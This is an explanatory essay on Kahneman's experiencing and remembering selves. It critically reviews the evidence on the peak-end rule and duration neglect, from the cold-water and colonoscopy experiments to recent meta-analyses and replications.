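# The experiencing self and the remembering self: whose evaluation of a life should count?

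## What are the experiencing self and the remembering self?

The experiencing self and the remembering self are the same person in two roles. The experiencing self is the person having feelings at each moment. The remembering self is the person looking back, giving the experience an overall score, and using that score to make choices. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew the distinction because the two roles can lead to different evaluations of the same period of life.

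Kahneman illustrates the difference between the two selves with a scratched recording. A music lover listens raptly to a long symphony, and near the end a scratch on the disc makes a shocking noise. In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis (2005) argue that the noise spoils only the memory, since the listener has already had half an hour of pleasure, although people often say that such an ending "ruined the whole experience". Kahneman (2010) told the story again in *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, this time crediting it to a man who had spoken up after one of his lectures and giving the length of the music as twenty minutes. The man was still upset about the noise. Kahneman thought the twenty good minutes counted for nothing to him because he had only the memory left.

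### Two roles, one person

The two roles are easiest to tell apart by the questions a person answers in each. A doctor who presses on a sore spot and asks "does it hurt now?" is addressing the experiencing self. One who asks "how have you been feeling lately?" is addressing the remembering self, as is a friend who asks about a holiday. The patient only has to notice whether it hurts to answer the first question, but answering the second requires recalling past feelings and combining them into one answer, and either step can go wrong. Kahneman and Riis therefore give reports of current feelings more authority than reports of past ones.

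They picture a life as a string of moments. They use a common estimate that the psychological present, the span a person experiences as "now", lasts up to three seconds. That makes about 20,000 moments in a waking day and over 500 million in seventy years, nearly all of which disappear without a trace. In their view, the experiencing self "barely has time to exist", while the remembering self is fairly stable and keeps the records.

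The evidence for the three-second figure is weaker than the chapter suggests. White (2017), in *The three-second "subjective present"*, reviewed the research behind it, including studies of how well people reproduce a length of time and how often an ambiguous picture flips. Most of the findings did not fit a three-second window, and White concluded that the brain binds events together on many time scales, none of them special. Some researchers still defend the idea. Zhao, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *The temporal transition zone*, asked people to reproduce a duration after a pause and found that the reproduced time grew with the pause up to about three seconds, then levelled off once the pause passed four. The distinction between the selves does not depend on how long a moment lasts. If moments are shorter, an hour of toothache contains more of them but the same amount of pain.

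The remembering self can be seen as one mode of the experiencing self, rather than a second person in the same head. When an interviewer suggested this to Kahneman in *Thinking about Thinking* (2011), he answered "Of course" and said that thinking about your life is an experience that you have. He kept the two terms because people rarely take stock of their lives, and how they feel when they do can be a poor guide to how they feel the rest of the time.

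### Four things called utility

Economists and philosophers use "utility" for how good an outcome is for someone, and the distinction between the two selves shows that the word covers several quantities. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguished these quantities.

Moment utility (called "instant utility" in the 1997 paper) is how good or bad an experience feels at one instant. It can be positive or negative, with a natural zero where the experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Total utility is moment utility added up over an episode, meaning a bounded stretch of experience such as a medical procedure or a holiday. An observer calculates it from a record of the moments, using a rule for which the 1997 paper gives a formal theory, so the person need not feel it or think about it. Remembered utility is the overall score the person gives the episode afterwards.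 Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in the person's choices, which an observer infers from those choices.

In the symphony example, total utility is high and remembered utility is low. The paper also uses a case, suggested by the economist Paul Romer, in which decision utility differs from experience. A man with unusually profound amnesia has two toasters in his kitchen. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and snatches his hand away, so it clearly hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is again indifferent between the toasters. If he picks at random, he gets a shock on about half his mornings for as long as he keeps the left toaster.

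His decision utility for the two toasters is equal, but his moment utility while using them differs greatly. An economist who could see only his choices would wrongly conclude that the toasters are equally good for him. He has no memory of the experience, whereas the music lover has one that doesn't match what happened. In both cases, the person's next choice can draw only on whatever memory is left.

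*Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) raises a complication about the scratched record. Memory is a source of new pleasure and pain as well as a measure of past pleasure. The disappointed listener will go on reliving the disappointment, and may avoid other recordings of the same symphony. Each pang happens at some moment, so it counts towards total moment utility. The scratch therefore harmed the experiencing self beyond one unpleasant second, but the further harm came after the music had stopped. I think Kahneman's point about the half hour itself still holds, because later disappointment doesn't change how good those minutes were. But the total effect of the scratch also includes what the listener feels afterwards.

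### An example in numbers

Simple arithmetic can illustrate the gap between total and remembered utility. Suppose someone sits through an unpleasant episode, such as loud drilling, and rates the discomfort every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings are 2-5-8 in one episode and 2-5-8-4 in another. In both, the discomfort stops as soon as the episode ends.

| | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 |
|---|---|---|
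| Length | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Sum of the ratings | 15 | 19 |
| Worst rating | 8 | 8 |
| Last rating | 8 | 4 |
| Average of worst and last | 8 | 6 |

The longer episode is worse by the sum of the ratings, which stands in for total utility (19 against 15), but better by the average of the worst and last ratings (6 against 8). The first ranking doesn't depend on adding up discomfort scores. The longer episode contains everything in the shorter one plus five more minutes at level 4, which is worse than no discomfort. This is the principle of temporal monotonicity, that adding a painful period to an episode cannot make it better and adding a pleasant one cannot make it worse.

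*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) describes an experiment that Varey and Kahneman published in 1992. Participants read series of ratings that another person had supposedly given during episodes of 15 to 35 minutes, and judged how bad each episode was overall. They reliably judged the series 2-5-8-4 less aversive than 2-5-8. A later reanalysis of the data found that the peak and final ratings, weighted equally, explained 94% of the variance in the judgements. Adding duration explained another 3%.

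This pair of episodes alone would not show that the peak and the end matter, because the plain average of all the ratings is also lower for the longer episode (4.75 against 5). But the judgements depended heavily on whether discomfort was rising or falling, which counts against the plain average. Reversing 2-5-8 to 8-5-2 leaves the sum and the plain average unchanged but lowers the average of the worst and last ratings from 8 to 5.

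The peak-end rule is the finding that remembered utility is close to the average of the most intense moment and the last one. Duration neglect is the finding that the length of an episode has little effect on its remembered utility. Fredrickson and Kahneman define it more carefully as little or no *independent* effect. If a pain mounts as it goes on, a longer episode will have a worse peak and a worse end, so its length will affect remembered utility through them. The peak-end rule looks strangest when a pain stays at level 5, because it gives the same score to ten minutes as to ten hours. Kahneman did not believe that people are quite so indifferent to duration. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) expected it to matter when an episode runs far longer or shorter than people had expected.

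Fredrickson and Kahneman explain the pattern by contrasting a film with a handful of snapshots. A person who replayed an episode as a film could weight each part by how long it lasted. Someone who judges it from a few snapshots, which have no duration, will average the impressions and give most of the episode no weight.

Participants in the 1992 study judged a stranger's discomfort from a row of figures. They had nothing of their own to remember, so the result must come from how they combined the figures rather than from forgetting. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin add that people who judge such series one at a time mostly follow the peak-end rule, but when they choose directly between a long series and a short one, they almost always avoid the extra pain. They know that duration counts when they can compare the two. The study did not test whether people judge their own pain in the same way, but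 the 1993 experiment by Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, in which most participants chose to repeat the longer of two immersions in cold water, suggested that they do. Later research broadly supports the rule. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration.

### From pleasure to choice and back

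The idea of adding up pleasure is much older than the experiments. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who made pleasure and pain the measure of right action, used "utility" to mean these feelings. He listed fourteen simple pleasures and slightly fewer pains, and held that all of them could be measured on one scale. Read points out that Bentham also trusted choice as a measure of pleasure. If a man had no preference between a certain pleasure and the pleasure of owning a sum of money, Bentham counted the two as equal, and he saw no difference between what people choose and what they enjoy.

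In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that continually records the intensity of a person's pleasure and plots it as a curve. He represented the sum of happiness between two dates as the area between the curve and the zero line. Total utility in the 1997 paper derives from this idea.

Economists gradually gave up this programme and came to use "utility" to mean only the weight of outcomes in decisions. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report two standard arguments for the change. The first is that nobody can observe or measure another person's pleasure. The second is that nobody needs to, because rational people who want pleasure will choose what gives them the most of it, so their choices provide all the information needed.

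The 1997 paper answers the first argument with psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with physical stimuli. Loudness and felt warmth are just as private as pain, yet researchers measure them, and the relation between stimulus and report has a similar form in different people. The toasters and the peak-end rule answer the second argument. If people choose by a memory that leaves out duration, their choices can't reveal how much they enjoyed or suffered in total. The three authors say their analysis applies where a separate value judgement has already made experience a relevant standard. They leave that judgement to others, so their analysis doesn't commit them to Bentham's ethics.

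### Whose score to raise

A person choosing only for themselves may not notice the conflict, because the remembering self both makes the choice and later judges it. The conflict is easier to see when one person chooses for another. In his 2010 talk, Kahneman says that if the second week of a holiday is as pleasant as the first, two weeks are twice as good as one for the experiencing self but barely better for the remembering self, because the second week adds no new memories. A parent who can afford the second week has to decide whether it is worth the money. A doctor faces a harder choice when a few more minutes of mild pain would leave a patient with a better memory of a procedure.

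Governments face the same choice when they evaluate policies. In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explored what would happen if economists judged policies by measured experience instead of people's preferences. They thought this might avoid some errors, because people underestimate how much they will get used to changed circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are paying attention to.

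In assessing whole lives, Kahneman and Riis distinguish experienced well-being, which is how a person feels from moment to moment over a period, from evaluated well-being, which is how the person judges their life as a whole when asked. The two can differ, as in a survey of 1,018 working women in Texas, where divorced women reported slightly lower life satisfaction than married women but slightly better moods over the day.

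Kahneman and Riis offer no general rule for such cases. They would go by the quality of experience when the French report less satisfaction with their lives than Americans do and the gap may come from a national habit of grumbling. They allow that dissatisfaction could matter more than mood in the politics of a single country, because social movements arise when dissatisfied people agree on what is to blame and what to do about it.

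## What did the cold-water and colonoscopy studies find?

Kahneman and a few collaborators built the case for the peak-end rule in a series of studies published between 1993 and 2003. Each study compares people's reports of how an experience feels, given every second or minute while it lasts, with the score, ranking or choice they make once it is over. Unlike the participants in the 1992 study, the people in these experiments judged experiences they had just had themselves.

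### Film clips

Fredrickson and Kahneman needed episodes that they could lengthen without changing anything else. They chose twelve film clips with no plot. Six showed pleasant scenes, such as a puppy playing with a flower or penguins diving off a glacier, and six showed horrible ones, such as an amputation or the aftermath of the Hiroshima bombing. They cut a short version from roughly the first third of each clip. The pleasant clips ran about 37 seconds in the short version and 110 seconds in the long one, and the horrible clips ran about 29 and 84 seconds.

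Thirty-two students watched the short versions of half the clips and the long versions of the other half. As they watched, they moved a knob that lit as many as seven green lights for good feelings or seven red lights for bad ones, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each clip they marked a point on a line to show how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

The researchers then used correlations to test which features of the running record went with the overall score. Correlations run from -1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The researchers calculated one for each viewer across six clips, then averaged them over all the viewers. Kahneman and colleagues reported in 1997 that the average correlation between the peak-end average and the overall score was .77 for pleasant clips and .69 for unpleasant ones. With the peak-end average held constant,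 the length of a clip had almost no relation to its overall score (.06 and -.02).

The table in the original paper gives .78 for the peak and end together in the pleasant clips and .77 for the peak alone, so adding the end barely improved the prediction. In the unpleasant clips, the peak alone did better (.76) than the peak and end combined (.69). Viewers found these clips harder to bear as they went on, so the worst moment was usually close to the last one. The two measures correlated at .91, which made their effects hard to separate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people judge a clip by how intense it felt, but rather poor evidence that they give special weight to how it ended.

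Length did make some difference. Viewers rated the longer version of each of the six horrible clips as worse, averaging 65 out of 100 against 55 for the short versions. Fredrickson and Kahneman attributed this to the viewers' mounting distress, since the extra minute had no effect on the ratings beyond that.

For the pleasant clips the averages were 53 and 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For two of the six clips, the longer version was rated lower. Viewers gave the long film of waves breaking on a beach 45 and the short one 51, even though their running ratings stayed positive to the end. With only sixteen people seeing each version, a six-point gap for a single clip is weak evidence that adding more of a mildly pleasant experience can make the whole seem less pleasant, which would violate the principle of temporal monotonicity.

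The viewers did notice the difference in length. On average, they guessed that the long versions lasted twice as long as the short ones, when the long versions lasted three times as long.

A second experiment removed the knob, in case the running reports had drawn attention to the peak and the end. Ninety-six students watched the same clips and then ranked them for a videotape that the researchers said they would show to other people. For the horrible clips, the task was to keep the tape's overall unpleasantness as low as possible. The average correlation between a horrible clip's length and its rank was .24 among the half of the students who knew about the ranking task before watching, and .12 among those who learned of it only afterwards. Fredrickson and Kahneman had predicted that length would matter even less to people working from memory. The difference was in the predicted direction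 but fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

In their 1997 summary, Kahneman and colleagues wrote that length had not affected the rankings at all. That is true of the pleasant clips, but length had a small, statistically reliable effect on the rankings of the horrible clips in both halves of the sample.

### Cold water

Nobody in the film experiments had to watch a clip again, so the results could not show whether a misleading memory would lead someone to choose more suffering. Kahneman and colleagues tested this in 1993 with tubs of cold water.

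Thirty-two male students at the University of California, each paid $10, went through two trials. In the short trial, the student held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, which is painful but harmless. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while a hidden pump slowly warmed the water to about 15°C. Half of the students had the short trial first. After each trial, they spent seven minutes on a personality questionnaire.

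The students believed the study was about differences between the left and right hands, and nobody told them the two trials would differ. They expected a third trial, and the experimenter asked them beforehand which of the first two they would like to repeat, but no third trial took place.

Throughout both trials, the students used their free hand to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After a minute, the average was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, so the first minute felt about the same in both. In the last half minute of the long trial, twenty-one students reported a drop of at least two points, and their average fell from 8.5 to 4.4. The other eleven reported little or no relief, and two of them said the pain got worse.

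| Group | Chose to repeat the longer trial |
|---|---|
| Felt the pain ease by two points or more | 17 of 21 (81%) |
| Felt little or no easing | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| All participants | 22 of 32 (69%) |
| Replication without the discomfort scale | 24 of 37 (65%) |

The 80% figure often quoted for this experiment applies only to the first row. Across both experiments, 46 of 69 students (two thirds) chose the longer trial.

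The peak-end rule predicts the difference between the first two groups. For the students whose pain eased, the worst moments of the two trials were about equally bad. If we take 8.5 as the worst rating in both, the worst and last ratings average 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. For the students who felt no easing, the two averages are nearly the same, and those students split almost evenly.

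I find the eleven students more informative about duration. For the other 21, the long trial ended better, so someone who gave a lot of weight to the ending and some to the length might still have chosen it. The eleven had half as much pain again with almost nothing to make up for it. If length had counted for much, nearly all of them should have picked the short trial. But eleven is a very small number. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a probability of about .056 that a gap as large as the one between 17 of 21 and 5 of 11 would arise by chance. Kahneman and colleagues described the difference as significant in 1997, but it is borderline.

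After choosing, the students also compared the two trials on several scales. On average, they said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been easier to cope with. They also tended to say it had been less cold at its worst, although the lowest temperature was the same in both. Their choices correlated strongly with their comparisons of overall discomfort (.80) but barely with their comparisons of length (.16).

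Seventeen of the 32 students correctly identified the longer trial. Six thought that it had been the shorter one, and nine reported no difference. Kahneman and colleagues say that most of the students knew which was longer, and conclude that they had the information but didn't use it. For the 15 who didn't identify the longer trial, the simplest explanation is that they hadn't noticed the extra 30 seconds. The researchers' account fits the other 17 better. One student, having just compared the lengths, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

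Two features of the design may have made the preferences look a little firmer than they were. The experimenter asked about the choice twice, once for a third trial that day and once for a paid return visit the next day, and the researchers replaced two students whose answers didn't agree. They also used only healthy young men. Reporting pain every second might have made the worst and last moments stand out, but when the replication omitted the reports, the share choosing the longer trial hardly changed. Researchers later disagreed about whether the students who chose it were making a mistake.

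### Colonoscopy and lithotripsy

A minute of cold water is a poor substitute for pain that a person has reason to fear. In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) followed 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Donald Redelmeier, a physician in Toronto, had also worked on the cold-water experiment.

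The researchers recorded the patients' pain during the procedure and afterwards asked them to judge the total amount of pain they had felt. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 minutes to more than an hour. The remembered total correlated at .64 with the worst pain and .44 with the pain of the last three minutes, but patients did not remember long procedures as especially bad. Colonoscopy tended to hurt more at the start than at the end, while lithotripsy tended to begin gently and get worse. Remembered pain followed the same pattern in both, which makes it less likely that the result came from a peculiarity of one procedure.

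Kahneman and colleagues report that the colonoscopy patients' overall ratings correlated at .67 with the peak-end average but at only .03 with the length of the procedure. The same pattern appeared when patients ranked the colonoscopy against other unpleasant events, such as stubbing a toe or an average visit to the dentist, and when they said whether they would prefer another colonoscopy or a barium enema.

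Kahneman often illustrates the result with the pain records of two patients. Patient A's colonoscopy lasted 8 minutes and stopped when the pain was near its peak of 8 out of 10. Patient B's lasted 24 minutes and reached the same peak, but the pain eased over the second half, according to the LitCharts study guide to Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Most people who look at the two graphs say that B had the worse time, but A had the worse memory of the procedure, as the peak-end rule predicts.

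A correlation of .67 is strong for this kind of research, but it leaves more than half of the variation in patients' memories unexplained (.67 squared is about .45), far more than in the 1992 study.

Comparing pain ratings and minutes as predictors also tends to make duration look weaker than it is, because people use rating scales differently. A patient who gives high numbers to everything will report a high peak, a high end and a high total, and this habit alone will make the three correlate. Duration in minutes doesn't depend on how the patient uses the scale, so its correlation with the total gets no such boost.

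The researchers had an observer estimate the pain of 53 of the colonoscopy patients every minute, instead of asking those patients for running ratings. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated at .71 with the patients' own later judgements, so the pattern can't come only from how each patient used the scale.

The doctors who carried out the procedures also neglected duration when judging their patients' pain. Their overall ratings of discomfort followed the peak and the end, and their views on whether they should have used more anaesthetic barely correlated with how long the procedure had lasted (.05).

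### Unpleasant sounds

The students in the cold-water experiment made only one real choice between the trials, so they had no chance to learn from a bad one. Trials with noise are easier to repeat than trials with cold water. Kahneman and Charles Schreiber, another of the cold-water researchers, played people pairs of unpleasant sounds, one straight after the other, and asked which they would rather hear again later.

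In one pair, the first sound lasted ten seconds at 78 decibels. The second was the same sound followed by four seconds at 66 decibels, which is much quieter but still unpleasant. Kahneman and colleagues report a significant preference for the longer sound in pairs like this. Listeners made ten decisions in a row, five of them between a long sound and a short one, and the preference did not fade. Ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation because the sounds were so short and close together.

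The 1997 paper acknowledges that these experiments were narrow. The episodes were brief, participants had nothing to do but endure or watch, and no episode mixed pleasant moments with unpleasant ones. A holiday or a marriage differs in all three ways. In 1993, Fredrickson and Kahneman had already warned against applying results from episodes of seconds or minutes to experiences that last for months, such as a prison sentence. If convicts gradually get used to prison, a longer sentence might leave a better memory of it, but nobody had tested this.

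### The randomised colonoscopy trial

In the 1996 study, the researchers could only observe how procedures happened to end. To test whether a gentler ending causes a better memory, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman changed the ending in a trial with 682 patients at a Toronto hospital in 1994 and 1995. *Memories of colonoscopy*, published in 2003, reports the results.

The staff had a sealed envelope of instructions for each patient, which they opened only after the tube was fully inserted so that the instructions couldn't influence the earlier stages. The doctor finished as usual in 345 cases, and in the other 337 left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came before. The patients did not know which group they were in. They rated their pain every minute, and after the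 drugs wore off they rated the total discomfort and ranked the colonoscopy among eight unpleasant experiences.

| | Usual ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Length (minutes) | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight bad experiences (8 = worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
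| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The differences in final pain, remembered discomfort and rank were all statistically reliable. Fewer patients in the extended group put the colonoscopy at the bottom of their list (8% against 14%). The researchers assigned the endings at random, so these results are much better evidence that endings matter than the correlations in the earlier studies. The effect is modest, though, since half a point is a fifth of the typical spread in patients' scores.

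The first two rows of the table suggest that the two groups went through similar amounts of pain. Their procedures differed in length by less than a minute on average, and average pain was no higher in the extended group. The abstract of *Memories of colonoscopy* mentions neither comparison. Multiplying average pain by length gives a rough total of 97 for the extended group and 99 for the other.

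Leaving the tube in longer caused patients some extra discomfort, but too little to show up against the ordinary differences between two groups of patients. In practice, the colonoscopy trial compares two groups with about the same amount of recorded pain, one of which had a gentler ending. The cold-water experiment is better evidence of people clearly having more pain and remembering it as less.

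The small difference in average pain could also have contributed to the difference in memory. Based on the correlation between average pain and remembered discomfort, and the spread of the scores, a gap of 0.2 in average pain would correspond to a gap of very roughly 0.15 in remembered discomfort. Part of the gap in average pain came from the gentler ending itself. Even so, average pain would not account for most of the half-point difference in memory.

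The trial's correlations fit poorly with a simple version of the peak-end rule. Redelmeier and colleagues found that average pain over the whole procedure was the best single predictor of remembered discomfort (.56), followed by the worst pain (.44) and pain in the middle (.40). Pain in the last three minutes (.33) predicted it about as well as pain in the first three (.32). Correlations with patients' rankings of the colonoscopy against other experiences were lower, but in nearly the same order.

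These figures are for the peak and the end separately, so we can't use them to compare the average of the two with the average of the whole episode. They are evidence against the idea that people forget the rest of the episode. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (2025), a paper on the ethics of such extensions, describes the average feeling during an experience as information that people retain but do not use when they evaluate the experience. But in the largest of the original studies, that average tracked people's evaluations more closely than either the peak or the end alone.

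Duration neglect was better supported. The correlation between the procedure's length and remembered discomfort was only .10, even though longer colonoscopies were no milder per minute and so generally involved more total pain. About nine in ten patients had been given medication, most often midazolam, a sedative that impairs memory and might have blurred their sense of time, but the correlation was .01 among patients who had none.

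The researchers also hoped that patients with a better memory of the procedure would be more willing to come back, because repeated colonoscopies can catch bowel cancer early. Their principal analysis therefore compared return rates, with enough patients for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. After a median of 5.3 years, the difference was five points (53% against 48%), which was not statistically significant.

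The result became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they were having this one and whether the doctor had found anything abnormal. The odds of returning were then 41% higher in the extended group, with a confidence interval from 2% to 96%. The abstract reports this figure but not the unadjusted comparison.

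The adjustment is reasonable. By chance, the extended group contained more people who had never had a colonoscopy and more whose results were normal. Both kinds of patient are less likely to return, whatever they remember, so the raw figures probably understate the effect. But the researchers chose the three factors with a statistical procedure that searched their own data for the strongest predictors, and an effect that appears only after adjusting for factors chosen this way needs a second trial to confirm it. The gain was also concentrated in patients who had few of the usual reasons to return, of whom 43% came back after the extended ending and 32% after the usual one. Among the other patients, 72% came back after the extended ending and 71% after the usual one.

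The same data include more direct evidence about which of the two selves decides whether to return. Patients' later judgements of the colonoscopy significantly predicted whether they would come back, but none of the pain measures they gave during the procedure did. Of those who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. Memory was only one of several influences. Not everyone needed a second colonoscopy, and the researchers did not know what the doctors had advised. Among patients whose colonoscopy was itself a follow-up, 73% returned in both groups.

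## How far does the peak-end rule hold, and what produces it?

In the Toronto colonoscopy trial, average pain over the whole procedure predicted patients' memories better than either the worst moment or the last few minutes. Alaybek and colleagues found a similar pattern in the wider literature when they combined 174 effect sizes from research on how people's overall judgements of an experience relate to their ratings of its parts. The peak-end measure correlated at .58 with the overall judgement (95% confidence interval .49 to .66), but the plain average of all the ratings did about as well. The opening of an experience, its least intense part, its trend and its variability all predicted the judgement less well than the peak-end measure, and duration had essentially no effect.

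The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence for duration neglect, but much weaker evidence that people judge an experience only by its peak and its end.

### Two moments or an average?

An episode's peak, ending and average discomfort tend to be correlated, so a measure based on any of them can predict memory well even if people don't use that measure to form their memories. Suppose someone rates discomfort four times during each of six episodes, on a scale from 0 to 10.

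| Ratings | Average of worst and last | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3-2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2-4-5-3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4-6-7-5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 6-8-9-7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 8-1-1-2 | 5 | 3 |
| 5-5-5-5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first four episodes, the peak-end score is half a point above the plain average. If people remembered these episodes by their plain average, their memories would still correlate perfectly with the peak-end score. Only the last two rows can distinguish the two explanations. By the peak-end rule, one sharp pain followed by near-comfort is as bad as a steady 5, but by the plain average it is much milder.

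Few everyday episodes seem to be that lopsided. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) review earlier studies in which people's peak feeling correlated with their average feeling at .79 to .84, and their feeling at the end correlated with the average at .60 to .69. They warn that a study has to control for the average before it can show that people rely too heavily on peaks or endings, and that some of the studies usually cited for the rule did not do this.

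The two selves still conflict if people judge an episode by its average pain rather than by its peak and end. An average ignores duration, as the peak-end rule does, and it violates temporal monotonicity because adding mild pain to a severe episode lowers the average. In the cold-water experiment, the extra half minute lowered the average pain as well as the pain at the end, so a student who judged the trials by their averages would also have chosen the longer one. Which rule people use matters more to someone trying to improve a memory. If people average, easing the pain in the middle of a procedure should help as much as easing it for the same length of time at the end.

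### Do endings have special weight?

To show that endings count for more, an experimenter would have to put the same mild stretch at the beginning or in the middle and find that it helps less there. Neither the colonoscopy trial nor the cold-water experiment made this comparison.

In experiments published in 2016, the marketing researchers Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis reproduced results that fit the end effect, but also found evidence that other processes were driving them. They concluded that part of an experience does not get extra weight simply because it comes last. A New York Magazine article, excerpted in NYU Stern's *Professor Tom Meyvis' research on memory and the "end effect" is featured*, said the findings suggested that the end effect "may not be real". That goes a little further than their conclusion, because a better ending can still improve a memory, as it did in the colonoscopy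 trial, even if the same improvement would have worked equally well earlier.

Knowing that something is about to end can also change how it feels at the time. Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth gave 52 students up to five different chocolates to taste, without telling them how many there would be. According to the University of Michigan's *Experiences are better when we know they're about to end*, people often view the last moments of an event positively just because they are the last. The influence of a good ending may therefore partly reflect accurate memory. If the final chocolate does taste better, it has higher moment utility, and a fair record of the tasting should include that.

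In a 2008 study, Do, Rupert and Wolford found that people were less satisfied with a good gift followed by a lesser one than with the good gift alone, as the peak-end rule predicts, even though they received more. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) describes three attempts to repeat this with 988 people aged 2 to 97. Some received one gift and others received two, in either order, and then rated their satisfaction. The researchers found little evidence for the rule in children or adults. The large sample makes this failure informative, but it concerns an extension of the rule. Unlike a minute of pain, receiving a toy and then a sweet is hardly a single feeling that develops over time.

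The rule did better in a small recent test of a vocabulary app. In *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, Xie and Li (2026) had 32 Chinese students learn either four or eight English words, tasks expected to take about one and a half or three minutes. The students' overall feelings about the task correlated at .76 with the peak-end average but only .31 with the average rating of all the pages. However, the students rated the pages afterward, while watching a replay, so these ratings were also memories. Doubling the number of words made no reliable difference to the students' overall feelings, but with sixteen people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed one.

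In a second experiment with 56 students, Xie and Li added more attractive colours and friendly cartoon-like graphics to the page that announced the task was complete, to the final check-in page, or to both. Each change improved the students' feelings about the task, but the second helped less when the first was already in place. No group saw the same graphics on an ordinary learning page, so the experiment shows that a nicer ending helps, but not whether the graphics help more at the end than elsewhere.

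### Ordinary days, holidays and childbirth

The peak-end rule does worse for a day or a holiday, which is more varied than a film clip. In a study published in 2009 by the psychologist Talya Miron-Shatz, participants in three countries divided a day into episodes and said how they had felt in each. As summarised in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, the best predictor of how people judged the whole day was their average feeling, weighted by how long each episode lasted. People largely ignored how the day ended, and peaks mattered mainly for comparative judgements.

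This is evidence that people can take account of how long the parts of an experience last. It doesn't contradict duration neglect for whole episodes, since all days are about the same length. The last thing most people do in a day, such as brushing their teeth, is also a poor candidate for an ending, because it doesn't conclude the day in the way that removing the tube concludes a patient's procedure.

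In a 2008 study, Kemp, Burt and Furneaux tested the rule on holidays by having students report their happiness each day by text message. The rule did not predict especially well how happy the students later said the holiday had been. Their happiness during the most memorable or unusual 24 hours was a better predictor. A day can be memorable without being the happiest or the last.

The peak-end rule may also weaken with time. Geng and colleagues found in 2013 that peaks and endings predicted people's evaluations at first but lost their influence between three and seven weeks later. After that, people relied more on general knowledge about that kind of event. Scharbert and colleagues point out that the study did not control for average feelings and that its "momentary" reports were made daily, so they already involved looking back.

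Their own, much larger study used four samples totalling 1,889 people, mostly in Germany. Participants reported how happy they felt at four or five random times a day for four weeks. Afterwards they rated their general happiness, and some also either rated their happiness over the four weeks or estimated their average response. The researchers predicted these later answers from the average of all the reports, then checked whether adding the happiest and the most recent reports improved the prediction. The table gives the share of the variation between people that each set of measures explained.

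| Later question | Average alone | Plus happiest and last moment | Plus happiest and last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness in general | 45.7% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| Happiness over the past four weeks | 34.2% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Own average response | 54.9% | 55.1% | 56.3% |

Scharbert and colleagues conclude that peaks and endings have a disproportionate influence, and ten of the eighteen effects they tested were statistically significant. But the improvements in the table are tiny. Single moments had their clearest effect on how people answered a question about their happiness "in general", not about those four weeks. Someone who answers it partly by how they feel that day isn't necessarily misremembering the month.

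The study may understate the importance of peaks. Happiness in people's best moments averaged 5.5 on a scale that stopped at 6, so peaks varied too little from person to person to predict much. The researchers also counted only the happiest moments as peaks, although people might instead remember the worst moment of a month.

People also remembered being somewhat happier than they had reported at the time, and much more anxious and stressed. Asking them to estimate their average response, rather than how they had felt over the past four weeks, roughly halved the exaggeration of anxiety and more than halved that of stress. The peak-end rule doesn't seem to explain either error, because it would lead people to overrate both their good and their bad feelings only if peaks had more influence than the study found.

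Childbirth is the main example of the rule holding over a long period. Chajut and colleagues (2014) compared women's pain ratings during labour with the pain they remembered two days and two months after the birth. Both times, the remembered pain was close to the average of the peak and final ratings, and the length of labour made little difference. Women who had an epidural towards the end remembered less pain, as the rule predicts. But these women were not selected at random, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the Toronto trial.

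Peaks and endings still influenced memories of labour after two months, whereas their influence faded after three to seven weeks in the study by Geng and colleagues. The intensity of labour may explain the difference, since people are less likely to need general knowledge about an event they remember vividly.

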